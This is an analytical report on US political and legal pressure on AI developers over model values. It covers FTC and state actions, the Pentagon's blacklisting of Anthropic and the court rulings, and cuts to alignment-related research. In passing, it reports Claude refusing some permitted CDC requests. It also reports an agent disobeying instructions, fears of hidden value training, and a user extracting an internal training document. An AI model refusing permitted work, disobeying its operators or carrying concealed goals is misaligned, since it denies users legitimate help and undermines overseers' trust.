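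Neither report mentions political slant, but the FTC declined to say more, and some of the timing is consistent with a wider inquiry. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer, around the time of its proposal. The official cited by Reuters said that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies before the Hugging Face attack, but did not say what they were.

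The FTC planned to demand information and compel executives to testify. Its targets included METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. Records about why an agent disobeyed its instructions would overlap with records about how a company trains values into a model, since both come from post-training. Investigators looking into hacking could therefore come across material on political values, though at present this is only a possibility. The investigation is not part of the backlash against "woke AI".

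### Missouri's letters about presidents and antisemitism

Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had already tried to use consumer-protection law against chatbots' political answers. On 9 July 2025, he wrote to the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' responses to a request to "rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". He complained that the chatbots had ranked Trump last, which he considered plainly false because Trump had moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, brokered the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and had Jewish family members.

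Bailey suggested that the companies might be breaking Missouri's law against deceptive business practices, because they presented their chatbots as unbiased sources of fact. He asked them to explain the answers and demanded all their documents about suppressing, down-ranking or obscuring any input to produce a deliberately curated response. Taken literally, the demand could cover much of a company's training work, since almost every stage of training involves suppressing something.

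Bailey's inquiry relied on a conservative website's test of six chatbots. He accused four companies, including Microsoft, although his own letters said that only three of the chatbots had placed Trump last. As The Verge pointed out, the website had reported that Microsoft's Copilot refused to rank the presidents at all. Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek reportedly put Trump first.

Critics also objected that Bailey had treated an opinion as a fact. People can check whether Trump moved the embassy, but how to weigh that against, say, his remarks after the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville is more a matter of judgment. The chatbot also hadn't volunteered its opinion, since the user had asked for a ranking. Microsoft received a letter even though Copilot had refused to give a ranking, which was arguably the most neutral response of the six.

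Bailey also suggested that the companies could lose the legal immunity that federal law gives to "neutral publishers" if their chatbots' answers were biased. He was referring to Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. That law does not require neutrality. It is unsettled whether the law protects a chatbot's own answers, but that does not depend on which party the answers favour.

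The letters do not appear to have led to a lawsuit or a settlement. Bailey left office that September to become co-deputy director of the FBI. The FTC's later theory is more careful than his because it requires deliberate steering, not just an answer that an official dislikes. To win under it, Missouri would have needed evidence that the companies had trained their chatbots to disparage Trump. Three different kinds of response from six chatbots to one question are not evidence of such training. Even without winning, Bailey could impose costs, since a company that receives such a letter has to pay lawyers to answer it. His letters are an example of jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to change what it says or carries.

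### Colorado's law and the charge of ideological bias

Colorado came under attack for an anti-discrimination law that barely touched on political opinions. In 2024, it became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The law required developers of such systems, and businesses using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The protected characteristics included race, sex, religion, age and military service. An ordinary chatbot that only gave information largely fell outside the law if its usage policy banned discriminatory content.

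In Executive Order 14365, Trump claimed that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. He left out the word "unlawful", which preceded that phrase in the law's definition. The omission matters because American discrimination law has long allowed some practices with unequal results if a business has a good enough reason for them.

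Trump's argument has a basis in arithmetic. Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts that 10% of applicants in one group and 15% in another will fail to repay. If the bank lends to everyone below a certain risk, it will probably approve a larger share of the first group. To approve both groups at the same rate, it would have to turn down some safer applicants or accept some riskier ones. Colorado did not require equal rates, though a cautious company might have aimed for them to avoid being sued. Even then, the bank could leave the model's predictions alone and change only its lending decisions, so no output would be false.

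In April 2026, xAI sued to block the Colorado law before it took effect. The company argued that the state would violate its freedom of speech by making it change its model to reflect the state's views on fairness. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side and said that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department objected that Colorado permitted some discrimination by exempting systems that businesses used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

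The court had not ruled on those claims when Colorado replaced the law on 14 May. Delays had already pushed the old law's start date to the end of June. The new law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies more on telling people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they have a right to an explanation and to human review. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

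The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) explains that the FTC's July proposal still names Colorado because the state's new law can hold AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes that their customers cause with their products. The FTC believes that companies could respond by making their models less accurate. If they did so without adequate disclosure, they could be deceiving customers, and obeying state law would be no excuse. The FTC says federal law would preempt Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict.

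The claim of deception is weak here because the customer is usually a business. A Colorado bank that buys lending software presumably expects it to comply with Colorado law. The claim would be stronger if a developer changed its software everywhere to comply with Colorado law and sold it to a Texas bank that didn't know about the change.

The FTC also created a problem for its own preemption argument. If a developer can satisfy the FTC by disclosing that its model follows Colorado's rules, as Steptoe recommends, it can obey both governments at once. The FTC could still prevail, because federal law can also displace a state law that obstructs its purpose, but it would have to explain how a disclosed effort to prevent discrimination obstructs a law against deception. TechFreedom (2026) argued in March, before the proposal appeared, that Section 5 by its terms preempts no state law. Steptoe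 calls it an open question whether courts will accept the FTC's position.

Civil-rights groups were more concerned with the effect on companies than with the legal mechanics. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. A company that tests its hiring software for racial bias and corrects what it finds might now worry about a federal complaint, but it could face a state complaint if it does nothing. The safest response would be to correct the bias and tell customers, which is reasonable to ask of a company. The danger is that a small company with no legal department will decide it is cheaper not to test.

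### Few state laws deal with political viewpoint

No state appears to have enacted a law that directly regulates the political viewpoint of a chatbot's answers. Texas came closest. Early drafts of its 2025 AI act included a clause against systems that intentionally discriminate on the basis of political viewpoint, but legislators removed it before passing the act, which took effect in January 2026.

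| Measure | Status | Effect on political viewpoint in AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint clause in early drafts of Texas's AI act | Removed before passage | Would have banned intentional discrimination by political viewpoint |
| Texas's AI act as passed in 2025 | In force | No separate viewpoint rule; bans systems built solely to infringe constitutional rights |
| Texas and Florida social media laws of 2021 | Enacted, then challenged in court | Restrict how platforms moderate users' posts, not what a model says |
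| Colorado's AI act of 2024 | Replaced before taking effect | None directly; covered discrimination in important decisions |
| Colorado's AI act of 2026 | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 | None directly; covers automated decisions about people |

The deleted Texas clause may not have done much about slant. Blocking a user for being a Republican is viewpoint discrimination, but a system that gives every user the same left-leaning answer treats its users alike, so a prosecutor would have had to argue that it discriminated against an opinion instead of a person. The clause also required intent, which would have raised the same difficulty over training text as the federal rules.

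Texas and Colorado did take opposite sides on whether intent matters when an AI system discriminates. Under the Texas act, an unequal effect on a protected group is not enough alone to show that a developer meant to discriminate. Colorado's 2024 law required developers to guard against unlawful effects whether or not anyone intended them. A company selling the same hiring software in both states could follow Colorado's stricter rule without breaking the Texas one, so here too the governments conflict less than the politics suggest.

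States may lack viewpoint laws partly because attorneys general don't need them. Every state has a general law against deceptive business practices, and Bailey needed only Missouri's to write his letters. A Democratic attorney general could use a similar law to ask xAI about Grok. Such inquiries are quicker to start than legislation and require no vote, but they leave companies unsure what the rule is.

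### A specification as defence and as evidence

A published specification could help a company accused of hidden steering. If a complaint alleged that a chatbot declines to say whether abortion is wrong, the company could show that it hid nothing if it had published a rule against taking sides on such questions and the app had mentioned and linked to it. A competitor that kept the same rule in an internal training manual would find this much harder to show. On this point, the FTC's theory gives companies a reason to be open in a way that outside researchers also want.

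The same document could help the other side. The FTC has to prove that steering was deliberate, and a specification records in the company's own words what it meant the model to do. A lawyer trying to prove that a model avoids stereotypes at the expense of accuracy would begin with the specification's sentence about stereotypes. Without a specification, investigators would have to infer the company's intentions from the model's answers or use their power to demand internal records, which takes longer.

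A specification may also count as a promise, and *SpecEval* found that models often violate their specifications. Suppose a company advertises that its model presents both sides of political disputes, but knows from its own tests that the model fails to do so in one answer out of five. A customer could say that the company misled the public, even though nobody steered the model towards either party. The accusation would be about the mismatch between the specification and the model's behaviour, which a company without a specification would not have.

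The wording of a specification affects this risk. "The model presents both sides" is a claim about the product, while "We train the model to present both sides" describes the company's effort and can be true even if the model often fails. OpenAI admits that its training lags behind its specification, which makes it harder to accuse the company of promising perfect obedience. A lawyer might go further and replace specific rules with broad aims that no one could prove false, but then customers could not learn from the document what the model had been trained to do. Publishing the failure rate next to each rule would protect the company better, because a customer who has been told that the model breaks a rule one time in five can't easily claim to have expected perfect compliance.

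## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic and the limits the Constitution sets

The costliest known government action against an AI developer over its stated principles concerned usage restrictions. In February 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and told military contractors to stop dealing with the company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. Perfectly balanced answers on abortion and gun control would not have prevented this dispute. But officials called the company "woke", and Anthropic's lawsuits tested how far the government may go in punishing a developer for its values.

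### From a $200 million contract to a ban

The Pentagon had been satisfied with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's final ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms allowed some offensive cyber operations and intelligence work but prohibited the two uses later in dispute. Anthropic could not technically enforce those terms because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model after delivery.

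In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar term mandatory for all the department's AI contracts in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The first argument is mainly about engineering, while the second is also a political judgment about what the law should forbid.

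Both sides argued their case in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on these uses, and gave an interview to The New York Times. On 24 February, Hegseth met him, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. Amodei replied in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

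President Trump responded on social media more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and its people "Leftwing nut jobs", and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth followed with a post about "sanctimonious rhetoric", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". He said that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Both men used the language of the "woke AI" dispute to attack a company's terms of service, and neither complained about anything Claude had said on a political topic.

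Several agencies acted within hours. GSA took Claude off the government's shared AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked it. An internal State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On 3 March, Hegseth signed the two formal designations, each under a different procurement law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the supporting analysis, a four-page memo. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

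Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood, they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By September, Anthropic was saying that the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and the actual loss is uncertain. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because she had blocked the measures by then.

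### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the two laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco, heard the rest. On 26 March, her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude, as everyone agreed, but that the government had gone much further. Trump's ban would have stopped even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Lin made her ruling final on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

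The D.C. Circuit was less receptive, declining in April to suspend the other designation while the case was pending. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply in wartime. The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

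| | Judge Lin (August) | D.C. Circuit majority (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether Anthropic posed one | No | Yes |
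| Why the government acted | Largely because Anthropic criticised it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic got a fair hearing | No, the government gave no notice beforehand | Yes, the Pentagon gave prompt notice and a chance to respond |

The two laws explain part of the disagreement, as AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* also says of the courts' earlier rulings. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) had to find only that Anthropic's restrictions might stop Claude from working as the Pentagon needed, not that the company was an adversary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

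The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not reach the free speech question. At the hearing in May, she had said that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

The courts also drew different conclusions from similar incidents. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin described one such case, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and she found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The majority also cited a dispute over whether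 the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about that use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

### The fear of a secretly trained model

The Pentagon's case rested partly on a fear about value alignment. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that argument after Anthropic showed that it could not access models it had already delivered. The government's lawyers then argued that the company could secretly train a future version of Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

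This argument is harder to dismiss, because a buyer can't work out a model's values by inspecting its weights. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, observed at the hearing that the Pentagon would soon need newer models, and that AI three months from now would be "totally different". Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that a model shows only in rare situations. She also said that any AI company could tamper with its model in the same way, which is a strong reason not to single out Anthropic. If the Pentagon was really worried about hidden training, it needed better tests of every supplier's models, and removing one supplier did little to provide them.

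The majority also described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution, and quoted Amodei's account of giving the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic publishes the constitution so that people know what to expect from Claude. The majority used its description of the training to help explain why the military could not be sure that Claude would follow instructions. A company's own account of its model can therefore be used as evidence against the company, as it can in a consumer-protection case.

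### Whether the government punished a refusal or a criticism

The courts' most important disagreement was over why the government acted. Both accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the government had harmed the company. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and it acted only when the talks broke down.

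Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a security risk. Officials first raised that possibility after the dispute reached the press, and they acted the day after Amodei's public statement. But that statement was both a refusal and a criticism, so the timing alone can't show which provoked the government.

The other evidence is mixed. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because two days before Amodei's statement he threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the contract term. Michael's memo supports Lin, since it lists the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons for the designation. The breadth of the measures also supports Lin, because a buyer worried about one contract term has no obvious reason to stop its contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Lin also noted that by April the White House was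 discussing collaboration on Anthropic's Mythos model, which is odd if officials believed the company was a saboteur. The best reading may be that Anthropic would have lost its Pentagon contract over the refusal in any case, and that its public criticism made the punishment harsher.

The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Lin's judgment removes the government-wide ban and the order against all other business with Anthropic. The government had appealed her March injunction, but the appeals court in California put that case on hold to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

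On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

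Anthropic's supporters came from both left and right. The American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google backed it in court. In National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, a conservative writer called it absurd to apply the label to the company. But a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

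### Retaliation and informal pressure

The First Amendment limits what the government may do about speech, but it does not stop a private company from choosing what its chatbot says. The three rules most relevant here bar the government from retaliating against speakers, coercing them through third parties, and misusing its power as a buyer.

A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government harmed it, and that the speech was a reason for the harm. In Lin's court, the speech only has to have been a substantial motive. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, which mattered a good deal in this case because the motives were mixed.

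Refusing to do something is not necessarily speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) points out that punishing a company for refusing to take part in an activity does not automatically violate the First Amendment. But it treats the words "WOKE COMPANY" as close to an admission that officials also disliked what Anthropic expressed. The same distinction would apply to a dispute over bias. A vendor would have a weak First Amendment claim if an agency dropped its chatbot for lecturing the staff, but a much stronger one if the agency dropped it because the vendor's chief executive had criticised the president.

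The government can also suppress speech indirectly, by pressuring companies a speaker depends on. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association said a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its support for gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats to punish or suppress views they dislike. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from free-speech groups supporting Anthropic, also cites an older case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In that case, a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution.

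Hegseth's order to contractors resembles the pressure in *Vullo* because it used their military business as leverage to isolate Anthropic. The government admitted in court that no statute allowed the order, but by then law firms had advised clients to reconsider their dealings with the company. Most jawboning is less blatant, and a court would have to decide, for example, whether the Missouri attorney general's letters amounted to a threat.

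Informal pressure is also hard to challenge when it works. A company that quietly changes its model to please an official has little reason to sue, and its users may never learn of the change. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people claimed that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue because they had not adequately tied their injuries to that pressure. A user who suspected that a chatbot had become more flattering about the president would face the same problem.

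### The government's freedom as a buyer

The government has more control over speech when it hires or buys than when it regulates the public. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish hauler in Kansas said that a county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such punishment, but that courts must weigh their speech against the government's interests as a buyer. Lin thought this test, which is more lenient toward the government, did not apply to Anthropic because barring a company from dealing with other private companies is not a purchase, and that the government would lose even if it did apply.

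The Constitution also limits the conditions that the government may attach to its money. In a 2013 case about funding to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that recipients adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its programme paid for but not what recipients believed or said outside it. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, made a similar argument in support of Anthropic, that the Pentagon's conditions went beyond the relevant contract.

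This limit is relevant to the "woke AI" rules. An agency can probably insist on a neutral assistant for its own staff, much as it can choose the wording of its own leaflets. Its legal position would be weaker if it refused to buy that assistant because the vendor sells a progressive chatbot to the public. The case is less clear if the agency won't accept a separate system prompt and objects to how the vendor trained its main model.

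### Whether a model's answers are speech

A law regulating the political slant of every chatbot would raise a different question, because the government would be regulating companies rather than buying from them. The closest precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws restricting how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere with those choices to "advance its own vision of ideological balance".

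A developer could argue that a model specification is an editorial policy. When Anthropic trains Claude to describe both sides of the abortion debate without choosing one, it makes the kind of decision a newspaper editor makes. On that view, a law requiring chatbots to be balanced would be as suspect as a law requiring balance from newspapers.

The comparison is imperfect because an editor reads an article before printing it, while nobody at Anthropic reads Claude's answer before the user does. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool decides which posts are hateful. A detailed specification would help a developer answer her, since it records the choices people made. A political slant that a model picked up by accident from internet text would be much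 harder to defend as the company's expression.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's answers are speech, or whose speech they would be. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. xAI's challenge to Colorado's anti-discrimination law might have led to a ruling on the question, but the state replaced the law first. Anthropic's case did not require a ruling on it, because the speech at issue was what Amodei and the company had said in public. Judge Lin also expressly left open Anthropic's claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. Even if a model has no rights and its developer did not choose the words, users could still argue that they have a right to receive the answers.

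AI safety advocates have reasons to be wary of a sweeping victory for developers. Strong protection for model outputs would make it hard for a state to dictate what chatbots say about gun control, but it could also let a developer challenge a law requiring its model to refuse help with biological weapons. The government would have a far better justification for the weapons law. The Federal Trade Commission's theory of undisclosed steering is less vulnerable to such challenges because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

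### What the case could teach another developer

Anthropic had published its views on safety for years while it gained security clearances and federal contracts. It got into trouble when it enforced its principles against a powerful customer and argued about it in public. Its experience therefore does not show that publishing principles is dangerous in itself. A developer that publishes a specification and never has to refuse an important buyer may suffer no harm from doing so.

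The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives a developer that expects such a dispute reason to be more cautious. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk. In addition, 38 employees of AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology. These are predictions, mostly from people who opposed the government's action. Testing them would require evidence of what Anthropic and other laboratories later published or withheld.

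A company that refuses a government demand only in private also has little basis for a retaliation claim if the government then punishes it. Lin could protect Anthropic partly because the company had objected publicly. Her injunction came less than a month after Trump's post and preserved much of the business Anthropic stood to lose. A smaller developer might not have been able to afford two lawsuits or survive until the injunction.

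The case is imperfect evidence about disputes over bias. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to delete two contract terms, which would not have required retraining Claude, but a complaint about bias is a demand to change the model or its system prompt. Judges also tend to defer to the military during a conflict, and they might defer less to a civilian agency that disliked a chatbot's answers about diversity. Still, officials did not always separate bias from vendors' usage policies. A GSA draft from the week after Trump's post combined a neutrality duty with a ban on refusals based on a vendor's own policies.

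It is also unclear how much Anthropic's political reputation contributed to its treatment. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" and said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. He was writing about a competitor during the dispute, so his account needs checking. Politics probably played a large part if OpenAI's contract contains limits as strict as the ones Anthropic wanted, but the contract term explains much more if OpenAI's contract allows the uses that Anthropic refused.

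## Whether the pressure reduces alignment research and its publication

A developer that has seen the government punish Anthropic has to decide how much to publish about its own AI model's values. Critics can attack a rule if the developer publishes it, but hiding it can cause a worse scandal if somebody finds it. A simple decision model shows how a company might weigh the two risks.

### Publishing, hiding or dropping a value choice

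Suppose a company has trained its model to follow a rule on a contested subject such as abortion. Publishing the rule might earn the trust of business customers or bring advice from outside researchers, but it could also provoke an attack. If the company hides the rule, someone may expose it. The company should publish the rule if the benefit of publishing plus the expected loss from exposure is greater than the expected loss from an attack. (An expected loss is a loss multiplied by its probability.)

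Here is an example with invented figures. Publishing the rule brings a benefit of 5 and a 20% chance of an attack that causes a loss of 50, so the expected loss is 10. Hiding the rule brings a 5% chance of an exposure that causes a loss of 80, so the expected loss is 4. The company should therefore publish only if the benefit exceeds 10 − 4 = 6, and since the benefit is 5, it hides the rule. If exposure caused a loss of 120, the expected loss from hiding would rise to 6 and the threshold would fall to 4. The company would then publish, even though an attack would be as likely and as damaging as before.

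Government pressure can work in both directions. Anthropic's losses in its dispute with the Pentagon give other companies reason to fear a loss greater than 50, while the Federal Trade Commission's proposed disclosure rule would increase the 80.

The actual chance of exposure may also be well above 5%, because a model's outputs can reveal how its developer trained it. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long internal document about the character Anthropic wanted the model to have. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, confirmed that Anthropic had trained Claude on the document and planned to release a full version. Anthropic published its new constitution in January 2026.

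The company has a third option, which is to drop the rule so that it has nothing to publish or hide.

| Option | Payoff if exposure costs 80 | Payoff if exposure costs 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the rule | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Hide the rule | −4 | −6 |
| Drop the rule | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs leave out the rule's own value to the company, such as better answers. A company would keep a rule worth 20 under either penalty, but would publish it only under the higher one. It would drop a rule worth 3 under either penalty. It would keep a rule worth 4.5 secretly under the lower penalty and drop it under the higher one. A higher penalty for secrecy can therefore make companies more open about the values they care about most, but also make them abandon some of the others.

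A research manager can easily drop a study of how training instils moral views, but a developer still needs some rules for its AI, which has to answer questions about abortion somehow. If this account is roughly right, political pressure should suppress optional research on contested values more than it suppresses model specifications.

### Grants cancelled by keyword

The best-documented losses are in federally funded university research. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025), the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American computer science, canceled about 430 grants worth $328 million in April 2025. Some funded work on AI or on detecting deepfakes, and nearly two dozen covered topics such as disinformation and election security. Many others aimed to help minority students enter science. The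 NSF's director said that the agency would no longer fund research against "misinformation" if the research could be used to infringe on Americans' free speech.

The NSF later told a court how it had chosen grants to cancel. Higher Ed Dive reports that the agency took its search terms from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who accused it of politicising science. Cruz's hundreds of terms included "hate speech", "historically" and "biases". The NSF then applied "general criteria" with an internal search tool instead of assessing each grant individually.

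The word "bias" is a problem for AI research because it has several technical meanings. It can mean a systematic error in a statistical estimate or one of the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Researchers also use it when they study whether chatbots lean left, as conservatives complain they do. A keyword search could flag those studies as readily as studies of racial discrimination.

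Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant she had thought was "totally safe", for teaching people about AI. She received no official explanation but suspected the reason was the word "misinformation" in the project's summary, Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported in The New York Times. When the reason for a cancellation is unclear, other researchers have to guess what to avoid and may avoid more than officials intended.

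The courts have reversed some of the cancellations. In May 2026, a federal appeals court ordered agencies to reinstate about $324 million in grants to University of California researchers, according to Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* (2026). It held that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by discriminating against the researchers' perceived viewpoints. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on 16 November. Researchers elsewhere have less protection. A judge in Washington refused to halt the cancellation of about 1,600 NSF grants, worth more than $1 billion, while a lawsuit continued, according to E&E News' *Trump’s NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants*.

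In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Department of Justice argued that the government may consider viewpoints when it decides which research to subsidise. It pointed out that President Biden had favoured grants that advanced racial equity. Every funder has to choose, and voters can reasonably expect a new president to choose differently. But if presidents may also cancel grants halfway through, a researcher planning a five-year study has to worry about the next president's politics as well as the current one's.

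Nobody appears to have counted how many of the cancelled grants concerned alignment. Judging by the grant descriptions, most were unrelated to AI, and the AI grants were more likely to deal with deepfakes or fairness than with making models honest.

### New wording at the standards institute

In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops methods of measurement, announced a consortium for its new AI Safety Institute. The consortium brought together more than 280 organisations, according to NIST. In March 2025, NIST sent members a revised research agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, the old version had encouraged members to find and fix discrimination by AI models based on traits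 such as race, gender and age.

The new agreement instead prioritized reducing "ideological bias," according to Wired, as cited in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*. That article is an interview about an open letter in which researchers defended the kind of work the agreement no longer mentioned. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the change had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners.

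Political redirection changed the wording around the government's AI safety work more than the work itself. The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and NIST dropped "Safety" from its consortium's name the following year, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes. The renamed consortium still has a group on chemical and biological security and another called "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026). The groups' names don't show how many people do the work or what they may publish.

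The centre has also studied political slant in Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. Officials who dislike the phrase "AI fairness" were willing to publish this research.

NIST's staff cuts are weaker evidence of hostility towards alignment research. In early 2025, Biometric Update cited reports that the agency was preparing to lay off 497 people, including more than half the staff of its semiconductor programme. That programme gave out subsidies for chip factories, so opposition to research on AI fairness would not by itself explain the cuts.

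### Evidence of self-censorship

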